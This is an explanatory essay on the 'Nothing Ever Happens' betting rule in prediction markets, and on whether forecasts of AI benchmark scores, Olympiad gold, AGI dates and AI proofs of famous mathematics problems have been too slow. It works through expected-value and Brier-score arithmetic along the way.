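# Does AI progress refute "Nothing Ever Happens"? The record of forecasts that were too slow

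## The betting rule and what would count against it

"Nothing Ever Happens" is an internet catchphrase that users of prediction markets have turned into a rule to bet against anything dramatic happening by a stated date. In these markets, people trade shares in the possible answers to a question, so the price of a share serves as a rough probability. Since 2021, forecasters, prediction markets and expert panels have often underestimated progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Some people cite that record as a counterexample to the rule, but whether it is one depends on which version of the rule they mean.

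The phrase comes from /pol/, 4chan's politics board. Know Your Meme's *Nothing Ever Happens* traces it there to July 2014 at the latest, when a user complained that the world was boring and begged for something to happen. It reversed an older joke, "It's Happening", that users posted in response to supposedly momentous news. The gambling version dates from April 2024. After Iran's defence minister announced a powerful blow against Israel, according to the Daily Dot, a Twitter user replied with an AI-generated picture of a man betting on "nothing ever happens", then joked about being massively in debt. Know Your Meme's *All In on Nothing Happens* (2024) follows the same joke to that year's stock market crash.

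By 2025 people were making this bet on Polymarket, a market where traders stake dollar-pegged cryptocurrency on future events. Blockworks' *Why investors should say ‘no’ more often* describes one user who made about $2.1 million betting "No" on seemingly everything. Some of the prices at the time show why the bet was attractive. Traders gave Canada a 4% chance of becoming the 51st US state by the end of 2025, and Jesus a 13% chance of returning before the release of the video game Grand Theft Auto VI.

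Three other platforms supply much of the forecasting record on AI. Manifold is a play-money market where any user can write a question. Metaculus users submit probabilities instead of trading, and the site combines these forecasts and scores them against the outcomes. Hypermind, a French company, runs forecasting contests with cash prizes.

### The 73% figure

The rule is based on Polymarket's accuracy page, which lists 73.3% of all resolved markets as "No". On 12 April 2026 Sterling Crispin, an artist and former Apple researcher, published a trading bot based on that figure. The bot, also named Nothing Ever Happens, buys "No" on Polymarket questions outside sports. Crispin excluded sports because the platform stores questions about who will win a game as Yes/No markets, where "No" may only mean that the other team won.

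According to the headline of Protos' *This bot only bets 'No' on Polymarket*, Crispin was losing money on the bot, but the article gives no figure for the losses. It mentions only a screenshot of a $2,859 portfolio, mostly for demonstration, and Crispin had warned followers not to expect profits. The bot's results are therefore poor evidence either way, and the arithmetic is more useful.

A Polymarket share pays one dollar if its answer turns out right and nothing if it turns out wrong. Suppose "No" costs *p* dollars and has a chance *q* of being right. The buyer gains 1 − *p* with probability *q* and loses *p* with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected gain per share is

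*q*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *q*)*p* = *q* − *p*.

The 73% figure is evidence only about *q*. A "No" share bought at 75 cents with a 73.3% chance of paying out loses 1.7 cents on average. At 95 cents, a winning share earns 5 cents and a losing one costs 95, so the buyer needs 19 wins to cover one loss. Someone who is right nine times in ten at that price loses an average of 5 cents a share. Any fees are an additional cost, as is the interest the money could have earned elsewhere while the bet was open.

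Crispin acknowledged the problem after the announcement went viral, writing that the bot has to buy below 73 cents in the long run. Its default ceiling is 65 cents, and it looks for new markets priced closer to 50. That leaves a margin of at least 8 cents, assuming the average for all markets also holds for the ones where traders think "Yes" unusually likely. But a question on which "No" costs 50 cents is unlikely to behave like the one about Canada.

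*Crowds Believe in You* (2026), a study of online prediction markets, gives an idea of how much of the margin is left after trading. Among markets about external events that were priced at 50% a week before closing, 48% ended in "Yes". Buying "No" on them would have gained about 2 cents a share, compared with the 23 cents that the 73% figure would suggest. Most of these markets had opened at a default price of 50%, and traders moved the average price 4.5 percentage points toward "No" within the first day. In effect, they already knew that such questions usually end in "No". The rule would have done better in markets about people's own futures, many of which were about goals people had set themselves. Only 39% of those priced at 50% a week before closing ended in "Yes", so buying "No" would have gained 11 cents a share.

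A high share of markets can end in "No" even when a lot happens, because Polymarket splits many events into several markets. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) gives the example of the 2024 presidential election, which had separate markets for Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and other candidates. One of those markets ended in "Yes" and the rest in "No". In the platform's Tech category, an event contains 4.24 traded markets on average. If exactly one answer per event came true, about 76% of Tech markets would end in "No" even though something happened every time. The share also depends on how questions are worded. "Will the minister resign by June?" and "Will the minister still be in office in June?" are nearly the same question, but the usual answer is "No" to the first and "Yes" to the second.

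The better argument for the rule is that traders may overpay for unlikely outcomes, as bettors do in horse racing. Economists call this the favourite–longshot bias. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe analysed 588 million Polymarket trades made between November 2022 and March 2026. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, while purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents. But the confidence interval for the longshot loss includes zero, and when they grouped related markets by event and gave each event equal weight, longshots gained 4.1 cents per dollar. In Tech, where most AI questions presumably fall, the result depends on the weighting. The study also sorts trades by price and not by side, so a "No" bought at 8 cents counts as a longshot too.

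In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett (2026) analyzed 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, a rival exchange, and found that traders systematically overbet "Yes" in markets that mostly settle "No". Much of the benefit goes to market makers, the professionals who post standing offers to buy and sell. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) found that prices in political markets on both exchanges are too close to 50%, so the likelier answer is somewhat underpriced, whether it is "No" or "Yes". These studies suggest that a patient buyer of well-chosen "No" shares may have a small edge, but they give no reason to expect a profit from buying "No" on everything.

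### Polymarket's "Nothing Ever Happens" markets

Polymarket also runs "Nothing Ever Happens" markets, each of which bundles several unlikely events and lets traders bet that none of them will occur before a deadline. When Protos wrote about the series, the annual edition for 2026 had drawn $489,000 in trading, with "Nothing" at 56%. The events Protos mentions for the series are a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, a bitcoin price of $1 million and an acquisition of Greenland by Trump. Accrue's *Nothing Ever Happens* gives the conditions for settling the US Strike Edition, which list American strikes on Venezuela, Iran, Colombia, Mexico and Cuba up to 31 March 2026. None of the events in either list concerns AI. "Nothing" lost the US Strike Edition after US military action met one of the conditions, and it also lost an edition named after the central banker Jerome Powell.

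A bet that nothing in such a bundle will happen is harder to win than a bet against any single event in it. Ten independent events with a 5% chance each leave only a 60% chance that none of them occurs, so traders could price the bundle at 56% while thinking every event on the list very unlikely. In the strike edition, the usual sides were also reversed. "Yes" meant that nothing had happened, so a bot that bought only "No" would have been betting on a military strike. Since the known triggers are wars, annexations and asset prices, wins and losses in these markets provide almost no evidence about AI.

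### Three readings of the rule

People arguing about the rule and AI tend to confuse a bet on events, a forecast of no change and a forecast of steady change, though different evidence would refute each.

In its original form, "Nothing Ever Happens" is a bet on "No" when a question asks whether something will happen by a given date. If it means only that most such questions end in "No", a majority of "Yes" answers on a list drawn up beforehand would refute it. A bettor needs the stronger claim that "No" is underpriced, which fails if "Yes" comes up more often than the prices implied. The first claim can be true when the second is false. Suppose traders give each of 100 AI milestones a 30% chance of arriving on time, and 45 do. Most of the questions have ended in "No", but a bettor who bought one "No" share on each at 70 cents has lost an average of 15 cents a share.

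A no-change forecast predicts that a quantity will stay at its present level. For an exchange rate this is a respectable baseline, and refuting it means showing that a rival forecast makes smaller errors over many cases. It is much easier to refute for AI, because much of the forecasting record concerns the best score so far on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks for measuring AI systems. The best score so far cannot fall, so a no-change forecast of it can only be exactly right or too low, and any progress counts against it.

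A trend forecast is a prediction that a quantity will keep changing at its recent rate. It fits the slogan in the looser sense that nothing *new* happens. AI keeps improving about as fast as before, without a breakthrough or a stall. Only a change of pace, whether a slowdown or a speed-up, would refute the forecast. Trend forecasts also have a good record against human judgment. Zucker's *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"* reports that in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, 82,000 predictions by 284 people barely beat chance and did worse than simple statistical models that extended recent trends.

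The same result can count against one of the three and not the others. Suppose the best AI system scores 40 on a benchmark, the best score has been rising by 10 points a year, and a market takes bets on whether it will pass 60 within twelve months. If the score reaches 52, the no-change forecast of 40 has missed by 12 points, the trend forecast of 50 has missed by 2, and "No" pays. If it reaches 75, all three have failed. Steady progress in AI is therefore enough to prove the no-change forecast wrong. It takes progress faster than the trend to undermine the trend forecast, and progress faster than market prices implied to undermine the rule of betting "No".

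Zucker's objection is narrower than the essay's title suggests. Zucker accepts that it is usually sensible to expect little change, but criticizes the rule for events that have no useful precedent. The main example is Covid-19. On 31 January 2020, the news site Vox asked on Twitter whether the virus would cause a deadly pandemic, and answered no. Zucker puts AI in the same class. If that is right, the rule should do worse on AI questions as a group than on ordinary ones, which can be tested. Anyone placing bets would still have the difficulty of deciding in advance which subjects lack a useful precedent.

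### Scoring a surprise

A forecast is an underprediction if it predicts less progress than occurred, or predicts progress later than it occurred. Forecasts of AI progress are often ranges, and the outcome's percentile is its position within the range. If a forecaster gave a 95% chance that a benchmark score would be 60 or below, and the score was exactly 60, the outcome fell at the 95th percentile. An outcome at the 99th percentile means far more progress than the forecaster expected. Well-judged ranges still produce a result above the 95th percentile about one time in twenty, so one such result proves little. The best-known underpredictions in AI are the 2021 forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. An underprediction does not show that the forecaster was following the betting rule, though a strict no-change forecast would have missed by more.

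The usual measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 5% chance scores (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 if it does not occur and (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 if it does. If the forecaster gives 5% on twenty questions and one of the events occurs, the average score is 0.0475. Even with that one very bad miss, this is better than the 0.05 from answering 0% every time or the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

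Superforecasters are generalists who earned the name through strong scores of this sort on short-range questions. Good Judgment, a company with a professional panel of them, reports in *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* that Polymarket did not match its panel's accuracy on central bank decisions. The company has an interest in that result, and skill at predicting the next interest-rate decision may not carry over to predicting AI several years ahead.

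One "Yes" among the same twenty questions cannot refute a rule about frequencies. If each event has a 5% chance and they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Five or more "Yes" answers would count against the rule, since under the same assumptions that would happen in only about one in 400 such lists.

That calculation requires a list of questions fixed before anyone knows the answers. Otherwise a critic can refute any rule of this kind by collecting AI's surprises and leaving out its failed promises, and a defender can rescue the rule by doing the reverse. The questions also need to be roughly independent, and AI questions often are not. One stronger model can settle a dozen benchmark questions in the same week, and those dozen misses may be little more evidence against the rule than a single miss.

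## The case against the rule: benchmark forecasts that were too low

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, launched a forecasting contest on Hypermind with AI questions fixed in advance. Forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They entered probability distributions rather than single numbers. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 across the four years.

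Steinhardt had helped to create two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. MATH consists of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. In one, the solver must work out how many different pairs of marbles a person can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles (the answer is seven). An AI system gets credit only if its final answer is right. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reports how six university students did on 20 of the problems, with an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved eight (40%), and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 (90%). The best AI system in the study scored 6.9%.

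*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and US history. Random guessing scores 25%. In that paper, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and experts were estimated to score about 89.8%.

The other two benchmarks test vision. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in a short video. The adversarial version of CIFAR-10 tests whether a system can still identify a picture that someone has altered to cause a mistake.

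The first forecasts came due on 30 June 2022:

| Benchmark | Hypermind forecast | Result | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (robustness) | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges. According to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had considered any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. If the ranges had been well calibrated and the four benchmarks independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. The true chance is probably somewhat higher, because the same advances in language models help with both MATH and MMLU. Robustness improved less than expected, so the contest also included a forecast that was too fast.

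The forecasters did expect large gains on MATH. Their central estimates rose from 12.7% for 2022 to 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, with a larger gain each year. Steinhardt was surprised at the time by how much progress they expected. But AI came within two points of the 2025 forecast three years early, and by 2025 leading models were scoring above 97% on a 500-problem subset of MATH.

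Hypermind's forecasters did slightly better than a no-change forecast of 6.9% for 2022, which would have missed by 43.4 points. A trend forecast would hardly have helped. Hendrycks and colleagues had calculated a trend from how accuracy rose with a model's number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. On that trend, a model would have needed about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%. GPT-3 had 1.75 × 10¹¹, and the model that scored 50.3% had 5.4 × 10¹¹. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded from the trend that large gains on MATH would require new methods, and new methods largely produced the gains that followed.

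### How Minerva reached 50.3%

The model was Google's Minerva, described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022). The Minerva team took an existing language model, PaLM, and trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Converting web pages to plain text had often stripped the formulas from earlier datasets, but the team took care to keep them.

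For each MATH problem, the researchers showed the model four worked examples, and it wrote out a solution step by step before answering. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues had found that models were less accurate when they wrote out their steps first, so a forecaster who read that result had little reason to expect much from the technique.

The last ingredient was majority voting. The largest version of Minerva produced 64 solutions to each problem, and the researchers took the most common final answer. Because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the correct answer can be the most common one even when most of the solutions are wrong.

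PaLM scored 8.8% on MATH. The further training raised this to 33.6%, and voting raised it to 50.3%. The smallest Minerva, with about one sixtieth as many parameters, scored 14.1% without voting, which was higher than both the full-sized PaLM's score and Hypermind's forecast. Size helped, but someone who correctly predicted the size of 2022's models could still have been badly wrong about MATH.

### Excuses for the forecasters

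Google published Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. Until then, the best published score on MATH was still 6.9%. Had the deadline been one day earlier, a no-change forecast would have been exactly right and Hypermind's would have been almost six points too high. A bet against AI passing 20% would have won with a 29 June deadline but lost with a 30 June one. The timing excuses only the 2022 forecast, though, because the same forecasters had predicted 21% for June 2023, when the best score was 69.6%.

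Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution could be, which may have made the forecasters look more confident than they were. Eli Lifland, a participant with a good forecasting record, thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside Lifland's 90% range without the limit. This explanation is weaker for MATH, where Lifland had not used the full width allowed and thought it 90% likely that the 50.3% result would have been above the 95th percentile anyway.

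The payouts were also small. Between 60 and 70 people shared the prizes, so the average was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 per question. It is reasonable to suspect that few of them spent long on their forecasts.

Steinhardt had commissioned a separate forecast that avoids both problems. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and an interest in AI, received about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026, using software that allowed any distribution. The 50.3% result, reached in 2022, was at around the 75th percentile of its forecast, so Samotsvety had given roughly a one-in-four chance to a higher score by 2026. Because the best score so far cannot fall, its probability for such a score by 2022 should have been no higher, and was presumably much lower. This failure is milder than Hypermind's, but it is hard to blame on the pay or the software.

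Another excuse is that there was almost nothing to extrapolate from. MATH was only a few months old, and researchers had tried it on just a handful of models. This explains why the central estimate was wrong, but having so little data is a reason to give a wider range. There was also a precedent in LAMBADA, a benchmark that tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The best LAMBADA score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's introduction.

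Machine-learning researchers might have done no better. Steinhardt had expected slower progress than Hypermind's forecasters did, and believed most colleagues expected even less. At least one person had told Steinhardt's group that MATH was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what AI could do. This is only an impression, because none of these researchers had published a forecast to compare with the result.

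In a discussion of *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland advised against updating too strongly on as few data points as MATH and MMLU, since an earlier tally of Metaculus's AI questions had given weak evidence that forecasts were too high.

### The next round, and forecasts for 2025

In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023 and explained the reasoning in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. They came from a one-hour exercise with the research group, which listed the improvements still available, such as a better way of choosing among Minerva's many answers, and looked at how quickly progress on other benchmarks had slowed after a big jump.

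The exercise shows how much a trend forecast depends on when it starts. MATH scores had risen by about 2.9 points a month since the benchmark appeared, and at that rate they would have reached 85.1% by June 2023. Steinhardt guessed that progress would continue at about 60% of that speed, which gave 71%, and settled on a median of 73%. The result was 69.6%, so the simplest trend forecast was more than 15 points too high, a year after trend forecasts for MATH had been far too low. On MMLU, where progress had been steadier, extending the recent rate of 1.2 points a month from 67.5% would have given about 82%, which was also Steinhardt's median. The result was 86.4%.

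In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt placed the results at the 41st percentile of his MATH forecast and the 66th percentile of his MMLU forecast. Metaculus did about as well, or slightly better. Hypermind's range contained the MATH score, but its forecasters missed badly on MMLU for the second year running, even though they had a month longer than Steinhardt. Their July median was 72.5%, but Steinhardt had calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models, Minerva and DeepMind's Chinchilla, would produce 74.2%.

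Two good forecasts are a small sample, and Steinhardt was also the judge of any unclear results on MATH. Still, the round suggests that the underprediction of 2021 was avoidable, at least over one year and with some knowledge of how the models worked. Some of the information forecasters lacked was secret. One participant in the Hypermind contest stayed out of the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

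More recent benchmark forecasts have been closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which 421 people predicted scores on five benchmarks for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also nearly right on a set of machine-learning research tasks. It was too low on Cybench, which uses tasks from cybersecurity competitions (62% against a result of 82%), and on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use (60% against 72.6%). It was too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software problems (88% against 80.9%).

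The respondents were unusual in that half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. People who already believed in rapid progress did not consistently underpredict it on benchmarks. A no-change forecast would have been too low on all five benchmarks, including by 47 points on Cybench and 48 on OSWorld.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

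From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test of generalist forecasters, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known.

Four of the AI outcomes stand out in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY, the only benchmark here that is new, tests the understanding of long texts. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what later happened:

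| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters made these predictions after Minerva's result was available. In the first stage of the tournament, they had put the 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at only 55%, which Steinhardt attributes to their failure to foresee Minerva. They later raised their forecasts, but not by enough. Both groups also expected the most expensive AI training run of 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million. Planned Obsolescence argued in 2023 that spending would probably pass $1 billion by 2025 and that this would lead to another leap in capability.

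The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics competition for secondary-school students. Shortly before the July 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that no AI system had yet achieved a gold-medal score. OpenAI announced a gold-medal score on 19 July. People had been betting for some time on whether AI would win gold, on markets and in private wagers such as *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*.

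Their Brier scores show how costly the two forecasts were:

- superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955
- subject experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

Both scores are close to 1, the worst possible. If no AI had reached gold by then, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.0074. The superforecasters' lower probability would have made their score about 0.007 better than the experts', but because an AI did reach gold, it made their score 0.119 worse.

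A forecast of 2.3% may still have been reasonable in 2022. If an event has a true chance *c*, a forecast of *f* has an expected Brier score of (*f* − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*), so the forecast closer to *c* does better on average. The superforecasters' 2.3% was therefore a better forecast than 8.6% if the true chance was below about 5.5%, the midpoint between them. A single result isn't enough to determine that chance. Someone who forecasts 2.3% each time should expect the event to happen on about one question in 43.

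The other three outcomes make bad luck a less convincing explanation. If the table's percentages are the chances of AI doing at least as well as it did, and the four questions were independent, the superforecasters' combined probability was about one in 32,000 and the experts' about one in 500. These figures exaggerate the evidence, because progress in language models affected all four questions. But even if an AI capable of Olympiad gold was certain to reach the other three scores, the superforecasters' probability for all four would have been only 2.3%.

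Across all 38 questions, the tournament gave the opposite result. Individual forecasters did not beat either an algorithm that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm and none that it beat the trend algorithm.

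Participants expected too much progress in green technology, the reverse of their mistake on AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, and the median expert predicted 600,000. The result was about 10,000. In both cases the experts expected more progress and were further from the truth. They may have done better on AI partly because they knew the field, but people who expect rapid progress in their own subject will look well informed whenever it happens to be moving fast. Across all the short-run questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

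## The case against the rule: AGI dates, markets and expert panels

People who think forecasters have been too slow on AI often cite the year in which Metaculus users expect artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means a system that can do most intellectual tasks as well as a person, but the exact definition varies between forecasting questions.

Metaculus has two main AGI questions. The easier one is about when someone will publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, such a system must do what a typical college graduate can easily do. For example, it must solve the math section of the SAT, an American college admission test, from a picture, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A single system must have all the skills and be able to explain how it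 works. The stricter question also requires expert knowledge in various fields, enough robotic skill to assemble a car from instructions, and a pass in a two-hour conversation test in which people try to expose the machine.

The median forecasts up to mid-2023 come from The Decoder. The later ones come from Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2026) and a copy of Metaculus's feed on Longterm Wiki.

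| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | Stricter AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| Mid-2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| Mid-2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Around the start of 2025 | October 2026 | July 2031 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| January 2026 | – | November 2033 |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | August 2032 |

January 2026 passed without a weakly general AI, at least by Metaculus's criteria, since the question was still open on 20 March. The median had once been even earlier, 18 October 2025, according to Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*. In March 2025, traders in that market gave weak AGI a 29% chance. One bet on "No" because the criteria included the game Montezuma's Revenge and required a single system. The question may stay open even when AI can do much harder things, because someone has to show all the listed skills in one system.

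### What a falling date proves

Forecasters really did change their minds between mid-2022 and mid-2023. Their expected date for weakly general AI moved almost 17 years earlier, probably because of progress in language models. The passing of time alone would have pushed the date later, because each uneventful month rules out the earliest possibilities. Part of the longer fall since 2020 may be due to a change in who was answering, as the number of forecasters grew from about 20 to 747.

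But a change of mind only shows that forecasters came to think their old date was too late. The old date, the new one or both could be wrong. If weakly general AI arrives in early 2028, the 2042 forecast will have been more than 14 years too late and the January 2026 forecast about two years too early. Until such a system arrives, nobody can count either forecast as an underprediction. An even-odds bet that it would not arrive by January 2026 would have won.

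That win is weak evidence for the rule, though. A median date leaves a 50% chance that the event comes later. Since mid-2023 the expected date has also kept moving away. It was about 30 months off in mid-2023, 22 months off in both December 2024 and July 2025, and 25 months off in March 2026. This looks like a series of broken promises, but a consistent forecaster could produce it without learning anything. Suppose the chance of arrival in any year is always *r*. The median wait is two years if there is a 50% chance of still waiting after two years:

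(1 − *r*)² = 0.5, so *r* ≈ 29%.

Someone who believes this will always name a date two years away, however many earlier dates have passed. The same assumption gives a nearly 40% chance that nothing would arrive between mid-2023 and March 2026.

The stricter date slipped by 28 months during 2025, which is more than the passing of a year would explain. 80,000 Hours attributes this partly to disappointment with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers had trained them on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and many people hoped the improvement would carry over to messier tasks, such as booking a flight, but it mostly did not. In addition, more than two thirds of the improvement came from giving the models more time to think, which was too expensive to keep increasing at the same rate.

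In February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger coding models, and opinion shifted back toward earlier dates. By 20 March the median forecast was 15 months earlier than in January. 80,000 Hours suspected that opinion had shifted too far both times, and did not know whether underlying progress had sped up at all.

Experts gave much later dates that spring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the April and May survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that it surveys regularly. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most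 of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. That implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

Metaculus's stricter definition of AGI also requires robotic skills, but its median date is 18 years earlier. The conditions for settling the question may explain some of the gap. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* can be settled by a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. A company could therefore settle it with an announcement alone.

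### Olympiad gold and the Millennium problems

Questions with a near deadline are better evidence because their outcomes are already known. Manifold's traders had put the chance of an Olympiad gold in 2025 at roughly 63–77%, so the gold that July did not surprise them. On Polymarket, "Yes" traded near zero at the end of 2025 even though the gold-level results were public by then, presumably because traders thought the results did not meet the market's written conditions.

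Users of the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had disagreed about a similar problem. One argued that a new model should count if it solved the most recent contest's problems after the event, as long as it had not seen them before. Someone who predicts AI's abilities correctly can still lose a bet because of how the market decides what counts.

Forecasters did much worse on how quickly AI would get from Olympiad problems to unsolved ones. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved only one before 2026. In early July 2025, a question page from Metaculus (2023) showed a median date of 10 January 2026 for a publicly available language model to win Olympiad gold. The median date was July 2036 for an AI to settle a Millennium problem independently,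 more than ten years later. OpenAI solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, 14 months after its Olympiad gold.

The comparison is a little unfair to the forecasters, because the Millennium question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which can take years. That question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), also had only 17 forecasters, who gave a 26.5% chance of an answer before 2030.

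The rule also held for some questions in mathematics. Manifold's *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, with a deadline of June 2025, resolved "No". Metaculus asked how many of the unsolved research problems in FrontierMath's open problems set AI would solve by May 2026, and the question resolved at "1 or fewer". A bettor who expected little from AI on unsolved mathematics would have been right until the spring of 2026, but badly wrong within six months.

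### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is that the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Mathematicians care about this because these points help them estimate how often prime numbers occur.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians verified the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

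Hardly anyone had forecast this. In October 2025, traders in Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* put the chance of no proof at 86%. They gave an AI model 3% and a human-AI collaboration 8%. In Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, traders had lowered the price from 5% in December 2025 to 3% by April 2026.

*Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that only days before the announcement, the median Metaculus date for a proof, by a human or an AI, was in 2035. A month earlier, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050.

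Some of these numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The Manifold market with the 86% price had only about 20 traders, betting play money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that many Metaculus users do not keep their forecasts up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. Forecasters also lacked inside information. According to Alpöge's own timeline, the work was finished on 16 November, so the proof may already have existed while the public median was still nine years away.

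There had been public signs of progress, however. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, which still improved a longstanding result about what fraction of the zeros lie on the line. Later, AI proved that no zero could be more than 3/8 away from the line; the previous bound was 1/2. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) mentions that result in recounting a dinner the evening before the announcement. Another guest had asked whether an AI proof was still several years off, and Aaronson replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

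Metaculus users responded to the signs by moving their forecast in the right direction, but far too slowly. Their median was in the 2040s in July, and it became at least five years earlier over the next four months.

Some bets on "No" can still win despite the proof, because a narrow question can fail on any of several conditions even when the dramatic event happens. "No" should pay in the market about OpenAI, because the proof came from a rival company. The market with three kinds of author is harder to settle. Alpöge chose the approach and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which sounds like a collaboration, but the market also requires publication in a prestigious journal.

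Traders gave higher odds on broader questions about AI and mathematics than on Riemann. In July 2025, Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31%. In April 2026, traders in Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* put the chance of a solution before 2027 at 29%. Outcomes with chances of around 30% happen often, so these prices are much weaker evidence of underprediction than the single-digit odds on Riemann.

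After the proof, forecasts may have overcorrected. On one real-money market, the chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within a week. P versus NP is another Millennium problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

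### Expert forecasts from 2025 and 2026

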